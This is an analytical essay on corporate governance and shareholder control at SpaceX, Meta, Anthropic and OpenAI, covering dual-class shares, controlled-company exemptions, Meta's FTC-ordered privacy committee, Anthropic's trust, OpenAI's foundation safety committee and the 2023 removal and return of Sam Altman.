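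Goshen and Hamdani make this argument from a founder's vision, and it is stronger for Musk than for many founders. He built SpaceX, and with 42% of the equity he bears much of the cost of his mistakes. The Council acknowledges that founder-led companies can create substantial value. RTÉ notes that structures like SpaceX's are common among founder-led technology companies, and investors knew the terms when they bought the shares.

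But Musk doesn't need to elect every director to protect long-term projects. The five Class B seats already give his chosen directors a majority on a board of eight or nine. If Class A shareholders alone elected the audit committee's members, Musk's directors could still approve a Mars mission or a new generation of AI models over those members' objections. Directors he didn't choose might leak information or slow decisions, but they could not overrule him. His argument also doesn't justify requiring shareholders to arbitrate claims about false accounts.

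### Botha, Glein and the Tesla merger

In October SpaceX confirmed that it had formed a special committee to evaluate a merger with Tesla, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. The Financial Times reported in November that Botha and Glein, two of the three members of SpaceX's audit committee, would lead the talks for SpaceX, and that three Tesla directors would lead them for Tesla. All five have long-standing ties to Musk, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX与特斯拉合并谈判由五名董事牵头，估值与换股比例成关键* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report. The deal could be worth as much as $3.5 trillion. Each side has hired its own financial advisers, and the main question is how many SpaceX shares to exchange for each Tesla share.

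Musk's financial interest depends on his stake in each company. Suppose he owns 42% of SpaceX and 20% of Tesla. If SpaceX overpaid by $100 billion, he would lose $42 billion as a SpaceX shareholder and gain $20 billion as a Tesla shareholder, for a net loss of $22 billion. If SpaceX underpaid by $100 billion, he would gain $22 billion. With these stakes, Tesla's public shareholders have more reason to worry about the price than SpaceX's do.

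But Musk, unlike other shareholders, could also gain control of Tesla's business. Tesla has one vote per share, and a merger could bring its business under a company in which he has most of the votes. He might accept a price that was bad for SpaceX to get that control. Botha and Glein are supposed to refuse such a price, but Musk can vote both of them off the board at the next annual meeting.

The Business Times' *Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) cites legal experts who thought objecting shareholders could do little about a merger. This seems truer of SpaceX than of Tesla. Musk can decide an ordinary SpaceX shareholder vote by himself, so Botha and Glein could better protect other shareholders by insisting on separate approval from public shareholders. At Tesla, more than half of all outstanding shares must support a deal, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla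 Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). The companies had not agreed on terms by Tesla's annual meeting on December 3.

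## Meta: a government-ordered committee under a controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg can elect every director of Meta, much as Musk can at SpaceX. But since 2020 Meta has had a committee that a federal agency ordered it to create, and Zuckerberg lacks the votes to remove its members just for doing their job. The agency was concerned about privacy rather than AI, but the committee is still the closest US precedent for a mandatory risk committee at a founder-controlled AI developer.

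### An independent board by choice

Meta's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares carry one. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg held 99.8% of Class B in April 2026, which gave him 60.8% of all votes. Those shares made up about 13.5% of the company, and he could sell nearly a third of them without losing his majority.

Zuckerberg's share of the votes is about 4.5 times his share of the company, while Musk's ratio at SpaceX is about two. Under the earlier formula, a controller who owns 13.5% of the company gains from a plan that destroys up to $6.40 of value for each dollar of private benefit. For a controller who owns 42%, the limit is about $1.40.

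Zuckerberg has not used his votes to award himself large amounts of stock, as some controllers do. He takes a $1 salary and no share awards, and most of his reported 2025 pay of $25.1 million paid for security and private flights. Meta's board defends the share structure as a way to focus on the long term. An investor who put $100 into Meta at the end of 2020 had $44 two years later and $243 by the end of 2025. A board that gave in to unhappy investors in 2022 might therefore have made a mistake. But $100 invested in Meta's chosen peer group would have grown to $445 over the same five years.

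Meta is a controlled company but does not use the exemption. It nominated twelve directors in 2026, and the board found all of them independent except Zuckerberg. Only independent directors sit on its standing committees. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) require an independent majority "notwithstanding" the company's controlled status. The board wrote those guidelines and can change them without asking shareholders.

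A promise of this kind offers some protection while it lasts. Investors would notice if Meta dropped it, and Zuckerberg would first have to get the independent directors to agree or replace some of them. But it offers little protection in a serious conflict, because a controller who wanted a friendlier board could change the guidelines before acting.

Some of the independent directors have close ties to Zuckerberg or Meta. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee on pay and nominations, was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg and his wife's philanthropic organization, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, from 2017 to 2019. Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, was due to leave the board in May 2026. Until then he sat on Meta's audit committee, which reviews deals with insiders, although Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025. Nasdaq's limit on such payments rises with the supplier's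 revenue, so the head of a very large supplier can still qualify as independent. Meta also pays most outside directors at least $425,000 a year in cash and shares, so they have more to lose than SpaceX's unpaid directors.

Many public shareholders want a different arrangement. Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy* reports that in 2019 outside shareholders cast 68% of their votes against the board's structure. In 2026 the board opposed proposals to give every share one vote and to publish voting results separately for each class of shares.

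### Zuckerberg's plan for non-voting shares

A dispute that began in 2016 shows how some of these independent directors negotiated with Zuckerberg. In 2015 he owned 15% of Facebook, as Meta was then called, and had 53% of its votes, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represented shareholders in the dispute. He wanted to give more to philanthropy but could part with only about $6 billion of stock before his share of the votes fell below 50.1%.

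Facebook's lawyers recommended creating a class of non-voting shares and distributing them to all shareholders as a dividend. Facebook planned to issue two of them for each existing share, so Zuckerberg could have sold two-thirds of his stake, reducing it from 15% of the company to 5%, without losing any votes.

Facebook appointed a special committee of independent directors to negotiate with Zuckerberg. Its members were Susan Desmond-Hellmann, who ran the Gates Foundation; Erskine Bowles, a former White House chief of staff; and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and close ally of Zuckerberg. Court filings later revealed that Andreessen told Zuckerberg about the committee's concerns and warned him which questions the other members would ask, according to Financial Advisor's *Facebook Investors Criticize Andreessen for Conflict of Interest*.

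Andreessen also coached Zuckerberg by text message while the committee was questioning him. Gizmodo's *Marc Andressen Sent Cheeky Texts to Mark Zuckerberg* reports that during a call on March 4, 2016, Andreessen wrote "This line of argument is not helping" and later "NOW WE'RE COOKING WITH GAS." Many of his messages were about how to persuade Bowles, the most skeptical member, who worried about a term that would let Zuckerberg spend two years in government without losing control of Facebook.

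The committee approved the plan in mid-April, and Andreessen texted Zuckerberg, "Mission accomplished." Facebook told Business Insider that it was confident the committee had followed a thorough and fair process. Shareholders approved the plan too, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to decide the result himself.

Public shareholders sued, alleging that the committee never asked its financial adviser whether the plan was fair to them and that the concessions it won from Zuckerberg were nearly meaningless. Facebook abandoned the plan just before the trial in September 2017, so no court ruled on the committee's conduct.

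Hollinger's audit committee had failed mostly through lack of effort, but here one of the negotiators was helping the other side. Desmond-Hellmann and Bowles could still have outvoted him. The other shareholders learned about the texts only because they sued. Andreessen remains on Meta's board, which still classifies him as independent.

Zuckerberg turned out not to need the plan. His share of the votes has risen since 2015, even though he owns slightly less of the company, because other holders of ten-vote shares have sold or converted nearly all of theirs. If he had been the only holder of ten-vote shares in 2015, his 15% stake would have carried 64% of the votes.

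### The committee the FTC ordered

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of violating a 2012 privacy order by misleading users about who could get their information and failing to run a reasonable privacy program. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook paid $5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations. It also accepted the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which lasts for 20 years, or longer if the government sues over a new violation.

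The order requires Meta's board to have an independent privacy committee and, despite the controlled-company exemption, an independent nominating committee. The board can nominate or appoint a director only if the nominating committee recommends that person. It also needs the nominating committee's recommendation to add directors to the privacy committee or remove them from it.

The order has its own test of independence, which excludes executives, employees and anyone whose relationships the nominating committee believes would interfere with independent judgment. The test sets no dollar limits. Members of the privacy committee must also understand privacy policies and compliance programs.

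The privacy committee must meet at least four times a year. Each quarter, managers must brief it on the privacy program, compliance with the order and unresolved risks. The committee also hears from an outside assessor, who reviews the program every two years. During each quarterly meeting, the committee spends some time alone with the assessor and other independent directors.

Meta cannot appoint or dismiss the assessor unless a majority of the committee approves. Under Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025), the committee also approves the employees who run the privacy program, and only a majority of its members can remove them. It can hire its own lawyers and consultants at Meta's expense. Zuckerberg must certify to the FTC every quarter that the program complies with the order.

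The FTC overstated the committee's powers in its press release, which described the committee as ending Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. Those powers resemble an audit committee's power over the auditor. The committee can find out what is happening and protect the people who check, but none of its listed powers lets it stop a product or overrule Zuckerberg. The order also leaves directors' fiduciary duties unchanged, so the members still owe them to the company and its shareholders, not to the users whose data is at risk.

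### Can Zuckerberg remove the committee's members?

The FTC (2019) told the public that only a supermajority of Facebook's board could fire members of the committee, but the order requires a vote of shareholders. It made Facebook add a clause to its charter under which removing a member "solely" for carrying out their duties under the order in good faith takes at least two-thirds of the voting power of all outstanding shares. The same threshold applies if shareholders give another reason to get around the rule.

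With 60.8% of the votes, Zuckerberg cannot meet this threshold alone and would need about 15% of other shareholders' votes. The two largest outside shareholders listed in Meta's proxy statement, BlackRock and FMR, hold 2.8% and 2.4% of all votes, so their combined support would leave him just short.

The order counts all outstanding votes, including those of shareholders who don't take part. This makes removal harder, though the difference would have been small in 2026. Holders of 92.19% of the votes took part in that year's annual meeting, Meta (2026) reported, so Zuckerberg had about 66% of the votes present.

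His share could still grow. By the earlier formula for ten-vote shares, he would reach two-thirds of the votes with a stake *x* at which

10*x* / (9*x* + 1) = 2/3, or *x* = 1/6

Zuckerberg's 13.5% would rise to one-sixth if Meta bought back about a fifth of its shares and he sold none. That would be extremely expensive, but no other shareholder would have to vote with him.

A more immediate weakness of the clause is the word "solely", which helps a controller who can point to a second reason for removal, such as poor attendance, because someone would then have to prove that this reason was a pretext. The clause also covers removal but not elections. All of Meta's directors face election every year, and Class B shares carry most of the votes. The nominating committee decides whom the board nominates, but shareholders can propose other candidates, and Zuckerberg has the votes to elect them.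 The FTC or a court might treat replacing a member this way as evasion, but as written the clause protects a member only until the next annual meeting.

The supermajority requirement also doesn't protect the nominating committee, whose members Zuckerberg can remove from the board with a simple majority. A more cooperative nominating committee could then recommend taking someone off the privacy committee while leaving them on the board, which requires no supermajority. Having to do all this in public, at a company that reports to the FTC, probably deters him more than the voting threshold does.

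### Disputes over how well the order has worked

Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter voted against the settlement in 2019. According to the FTC's later summary, both thought it did too little to fix the problems behind the violations or to deter new ones. In his dissent (FTC, 2019), Chopra called the immunity for Facebook's officers and directors "a giveaway" and argued that the company's advertising business rewarded harmful practices. The committee doesn't change that incentive, because its members oversee compliance and have no say over how Meta makes money.

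In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking its privacy commitments again and proposed a stricter order. Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reports that the changes would stop Meta from profiting from minors' data through targeted advertising. The FTC also wanted to bar new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy program fully complied. That would have given an outside reviewer the power to delay a launch, a power the committee lacks.

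The allegations are weaker evidence against the committee than they may appear. One set concerns Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, and includes violations of the 2012 order. Meta calls these two technical errors and says it disclosed them itself before the 2019 settlement, when the committee did not yet exist.

More relevantly, the FTC (2024) also alleged that Meta failed to establish an effective privacy program by the order's deadline. But Meta had 120 days to create the committee and 180 days to set up the program, so the committee might have been only two months old when the program was due. If the problems continued, the committee would bear more of the blame. Meta's lawyer told the FTC at a hearing that the company "vigorously" disputes the allegations (FTC, 2024).

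The matter was still unsettled after three years. In March 2024 two courts refused to halt the FTC's proceeding (Fortune, 2024). The FTC decided in January 2025 that it had the power to change the order, but in May an appeals court revived Meta's challenge to the proceeding. In April 2026 the government asked a court to deny Meta's renewed request to stop the case, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). A committee that depends on a government order can thus wait years to learn whether the government will enforce or strengthen that order.

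Shareholders brought their own case over Facebook's earlier privacy failures. They accused directors of failing to make the company obey the 2012 order and challenged the board's approval of the $5 billion payment, according to Meta's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The defendants denied wrongdoing but agreed to settle.

Zuckerberg had kept authority over his own board, including the power to decide whether a director's outside business created a conflict of interest. Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025) give that decision to the lead independent director, and the committee on pay and nominations will settle disagreements. Meta also agreed to give a board committee quarterly summaries of the privacy problems that whistleblowers report. The FTC had required independent committees five years earlier, but Zuckerberg's role in judging directors' conflicts ended only through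 a shareholder lawsuit.

### Who oversees AI at Meta

In June 2025 Meta merged its privacy committee with its audit committee. The combined committee oversees "product compliance," which includes generative AI, cybersecurity and the well-being of young users. It therefore has clearer responsibility for AI than any committee described in SpaceX's June prospectus. Its members must pass both Rule 10A-3's independence test and the FTC's.

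But overseeing compliance doesn't necessarily include asking whether a lawful model is too dangerous to release. Meta's full board oversees its AI strategy and the development of its most advanced models. A separate risk and strategy committee, created in June 2025, advises the board on balancing growth against risk. It met twice that year. Charles Songhurst, a technology investor, chairs it, and Andreessen is one of the other three members. Neither committee's listed duties mention tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

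The FTC's removal clause covers only the duties in its order, which concern privacy. Suppose a member of the audit and privacy committee objects that Meta is training a model on private messages in violation of the order. Zuckerberg can't remove that director for it without help from other shareholders. If the same director objects that the model could help someone make a weapon, a simple majority is enough:

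| Possible response | If the objection is about privacy under the order | If it is about other AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders remove the member from the board | Takes two-thirds of all votes | Takes a simple majority, which Zuckerberg has |
| The board takes the member off the committee | Needs the nominating committee's recommendation | Same |
| Zuckerberg elects someone else at the next annual meeting | Possible under the clause as written | Same |
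| The board handles the subject itself | The order's required reviews must stay with an independent committee | Possible |

The last row matters because Meta assigned AI to the committee voluntarily. The board can rewrite the committee's charter. The charter also lets the full board, including Zuckerberg, act in the committee's place on anything outside the committee's sole authority. The order provides for a privacy assessor, but AI has no equivalent, so the committee may have to rely on managers for its information unless it hires its own experts.

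The audit and privacy committee may also have too much to do. Meta planned for it to have three members from May 2026, the fewest Nasdaq allows: Nancy Killefer, a former McKinsey partner, as chair; John Arnold, an energy investor and philanthropist; and Alford. They are responsible for the accounts, deals with insiders, privacy, cybersecurity, child safety, climate policy and AI. Their experience is mostly in finance, management and compliance. Alford also still chairs the nominating committee, so one of the three members leads decisions on who joins or leaves the audit and privacy committee.

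## Anthropic and OpenAI: control without majority ownership

At SpaceX and Meta, a founder at each company can elect every director with his own shares. No founder can do that at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation that owns 26% of OpenAI elects all of OpenAI's. The trust and the foundation are both supposed to put a public mission ahead of profit. Both companies have a founder as chief executive.

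Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people the company affects and with the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form lets directors give up profit for safety, but they decide how to strike that balance, so it still matters who chooses them.

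### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic filed for its IPO on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
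| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, and the founders' single Class F share normally decides the elections of the other three.

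The trust is older than the founders' special share. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would get extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from outside shareholders. The IPO therefore increased the founders' formal power. Without Class F, Class A holders would decide the three general seats, and the founders own only a minority of Class A.

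According to Lichtenberg, each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and a block of 847 million shares that Anthropic put into a charitable fund is about 5% of the company. The seven founders therefore own only about 10% of the company between them. The votes from their Class A shares come on top of the 50.1%, so the founders have at least 55% of the general vote if they all vote the same way.

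Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. The earlier formula gives the most value that a plan could destroy, per dollar of private benefit, before the founders as a group would lose money on it:

| Share of their stock given away | Founders' share of the company | Founders' share of the general vote | Limit per dollar of private benefit |
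|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 55% | $9 |
| 80% | 2% | 51% | $49 |
| 98% | 0.2% | 50.2% | $499 |

By this measure, Anthropic's founders could end up with far weaker financial incentives than Zuckerberg, whose limit is $6.40. But they can't elect most of the board, and the formula assumes that controllers care only about money, which may not be true of people who give most of theirs away. The formula is also little help in judging risks to the public, which a founder with a large stake might be more tempted to take.

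Shareholders can also keep the votes on stock they give away. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

### How seven founders cast one vote

The company that holds the Class F share belongs to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. A majority of the founders who remain in the company decides how to vote the share. Without a majority, the share generally follows the Class A vote (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). For example, a candidate who won 60% of the Class A votes would also receive 60% of the Class F votes, so the ordinary shareholders would decide the election.

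Seven founders voting yes or no can tie only if someone abstains. A tie becomes more likely once one of them leaves, because six people can split evenly.

As founders leave, it also takes fewer of them to control the share. Four of the original seven make a majority, but if only three remain, two of them, possibly the Amodeis, could direct 50.1% of the general vote. The share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

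After that, Class A shareholders would elect the three general directors. They couldn't replace all three at once, because the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. The trust would keep its majority of the seats because Class T has no expiration date. Anthropic's plan for the founders' departure thus leaves the trust, not the public shareholders, as the strongest body in the company.

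### Trustees who choose their successors

The trust has five seats, four of them filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Fortune covered Stubbs's appointment in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

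Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Founders and investors therefore can't vote a trustee out, but the other trustees can decline to re-elect one. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and a body that picks its own members may keep picking similar people.

Anthropic defends the trust on the grounds that its members have nothing to gain from the company's profits. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it described the trustees as independent of management and investors, and said that they own no Anthropic equity. By that standard they are more independent than most directors in this account. The venture capitalists on SpaceX's audit committee, for instance, may want to invest with Musk again. The trust is weaker on expertise. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields its trustees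 are supposed to know, yet none of the four became known for work in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also less secure than it appears. One of those four seats carries additional approval requirements, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion article by an adviser on AI standards. If someone outside the trust can reject its candidate for that seat, the trust can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

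In early October one of the trust's four seats was empty. The board had three directors elected by the trust (the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis) and three others (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected). The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so he would have won any vote that split the board along those lines. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat, but a vacancy like this weakens a controller even when nobody has outvoted it.

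### Changing the trust or taking it to court

Anthropic disclosed early on that "failsafe" provisions allowed very large majorities of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by a critic who had asked whether the trust was powerless, found the voting thresholds in an older version of the charter but concluded that all of the critic's concerns still stood in some form. The autumn 2026 charter contained no such override. It let Class T become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. As loops pointed out, any way to dismantle the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

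Anthropic published that agreement with its IPO filing. Mowshowitz reads the new arrangements as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. The Class E shares matter here because they give employees a vote on certain protections, even though the shares have no economic value. Employees are a better safeguard than a second group of founders would be, since there are thousands of them and many joined because of the company's mission. But most also own stock or hope to, and they work for the founders, so they may be least willing to side with the trust when it is about to do something expensive.

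KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still legally have to follow the public-benefit provisions if someone who didn't share the company's mission acquired the Class T share.

Hardly any outside investor can enforce the trust's terms. According to Sharma, an investor or group needs at least 10% of the voting power outside the trust, not counting the Class F share or any shares that trustees own. They must have held that stake continuously for a year and keep it until the lawsuit ends, so someone who first bought at the IPO could not sue before November 2027. KSL gives Anthropic's expected value as $1.5 trillion. If voting shares made up two-thirds of that, a 10% stake would cost $100 billion, about twice as much as the stake needed to bring a derivative suit at SpaceX.

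Amazon and Google, which could afford such a stake, hold Class N shares, which have no votes. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company have their own rights to enforce the agreement. But if the trustees became too friendly with management, none of the three would have much reason to complain.

Shareholders have other remedies. Sharma notes that the 10% rule covers only the trust agreement. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock sue over whether its directors balanced their duties, but a court is unlikely to second-guess disinterested directors who considered the question in good faith.

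### A controlled company with a safety committee

Anthropic calls itself a controlled company in its prospectus. KSL attributes this status to the trust's power over the board rather than the founders' 50.1%. On that reading, Anthropic in effect determines control by counting the board seats each body fills when two bodies elect different directors.

Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have to be fully independent. This adds little to the founders' power over elections, because they already decide who fills the three general seats and the trust chooses its own directors. It may have more effect on the board's committees, because nominating committees often recommend who sits on the others, including, at a company like this, the one that oversees safety.

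Anthropic probably doesn't need the exemption for the board as a whole. Four of the six directors in early October were outsiders.

The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, so neither Amodei can join it. Only one of the four outsiders owed her seat to investors rather than the trust. Unless the general seats change hands, an audit committee of three must therefore include at least two directors whom the trust elected and the founders can't vote off the board. The same exchange rule applies to SpaceX's audit committee, but Anthropic's is in a stronger position because of who elects the directors.

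The safety and risk committee helps the board oversee the safety and security of Anthropic's models. In October it had two members, Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. Narasimhan is a doctor who ran drug development at Novartis before becoming its chief executive, so he knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product until the evidence is good enough. Neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, so they would depend on Anthropic's staff or outside advisers to tell them whether a test result was alarming.

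### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a business to raise money. In October 2025 it turned that business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. On paper, the foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, because no founder or investor elects any of OpenAI's directors.

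The foundation's board chooses its own members, much as Anthropic's trustees do. But a state attorney general can sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose, which gave the public a representative in the negotiations over the new structure. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions.

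Several of these conditions concern safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the company. It can require changes to safety measures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than the one directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have.

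The weakness in this arrangement is that the two boards have largely the same members. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except one also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive. The foundation's directors could dismiss the company's directors, but they would mostly have been dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

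The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. He serves only on the foundation's board, but the agreement with Delaware lets him observe the company's board meetings, so he can hear its plans without sharing responsibility for its results. The foundation also agreed that within a year it would have a second director without a seat on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He also observes the company's board without a vote.

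Two directors can ask awkward questions and warn the others, but the rest of the foundation's board can outvote them. After OpenAI removed Altman from the safety committee in 2024, its members were Kolter, the chair, and three directors who later held seats on both boards. Most members of such a committee also share responsibility for the company's commercial success.

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation has a financial stake in the company it controls. That stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so if halting a release had cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would have lost about $13 billion that it could have spent on charity. A foundation director might believe that the money would do more good than the delay, which makes this conflict of interest harder to notice than an ordinary one.

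Altman said in October 2025 that a stock market listing was OpenAI's most likely path because it needed so much capital. If OpenAI listed with its present structure, it would be a controlled company, since the foundation elects the whole board. Sitting on both boards would not disqualify outside directors from its audit committee, because Rule 10A-3 makes an exception for directors who serve at both a parent and its subsidiary. The agreements with the attorneys general, rather than any listing standard, would protect the safety committee for as long as those officials were willing to enforce them.

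A listing would at least require OpenAI to publish more. Aprill said it is "really hard to know" how well the company is governed, because it has to disclose so little.

### Who decides whether to release a model

At both companies, the first decision belongs to the chief executive:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors? | The trust elects four, and the founders' share normally decides the other three | The foundation elects all of them |
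| Who can remove them? | The trust can remove those it elects | The foundation can remove any of them |
| Who chooses the trustees or foundation directors? | The existing trustees | The existing foundation directors |
| Who is on the safety committee? | Two directors elected by the trust | Kolter and other foundation directors |
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates |
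| Who else has a formal say? | The board and the trust, in one kind of case | The safety committee, which can halt any release |

Anthropic tests each new model before release, including for abilities that would help cyberattackers, and may delay or restrict the model based on the results. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risk assessment and release plan are good enough. Sam McCandlish was the Responsible Scaling Officer until 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over. Both are among Anthropic's seven founders.

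The policy makes one exception. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead with a risky model relies heavily on the argument that it adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same risk. Requiring outside consent here is sensible, since every company in a race can make that argument.

Journalists have described the trust's power differently. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI points out that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the trust can block a few specified decisions, such as the approval of risk reports, but must otherwise work through the directors it elects. The trust's power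 over risk reports comes from a policy that Anthropic wrote and can rewrite, so it is less secure than the right to elect directors, which is in the charter.

For an ordinary release, then, Narasimhan and Liddell would have to persuade their colleagues. A board can normally overrule or dismiss its chief executive, and the directors elected by the trust would have enough votes to do so if all four seats were filled and they agreed. But the directors would first have to know that there was a decision to make, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that Anthropic's management leave such a decision to the board.

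At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or his designee decides whether it is safe enough to release. The safety committee can then halt the release without asking the company's board. It is the only board committee at the four AI developers examined here with an express power to stop a product. The privacy committee that the FTC ordered Meta to create lacks that power.

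The committee can halt a release, but its approval is not required, so the model goes out if the committee does nothing. Its members also need time and good information before the release, because a halt afterward achieves little. There is no public record of how often they have used this power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its work. This silence could be a sign of either weakness or success, as with an audit committee that never rejects a deal.

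### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, writing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The nonprofit's board, which controlled the company then as it does now, had six members: Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the outsiders formed the majority that removed Altman, at a meeting that left out Brockman, the board's chairman.

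Altman had no shares that could elect or remove a director. He was not a controller under any of the tests described earlier, from the exchanges' 50% to Delaware's one-third. The investors had no vote on the board either. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Microsoft's main power was its ability to hire OpenAI's staff. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. If they had left, the directors would have kept legal control of a company with almost no employees. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor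 and Larry Summers.

People still disagree about why this happened. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the cause was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The investigators concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. This is the most thorough inquiry so far, drawing on dozens of interviews and tens of thousands of documents. But OpenAI never published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it had joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

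Toner gave a harsher account in an interview that May. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, had sometimes lied to it, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. On her account, trust and safety are not so easy to separate, because a board that can't believe its chief executive can't oversee safety. Taylor replied by pointing to the investigation's findings.

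The wider lesson is also disputed. Toner and McCauley later argued in *The Economist* that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The events fit that view, because employees had a financial interest in supporting Altman when they signed their letter. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him.

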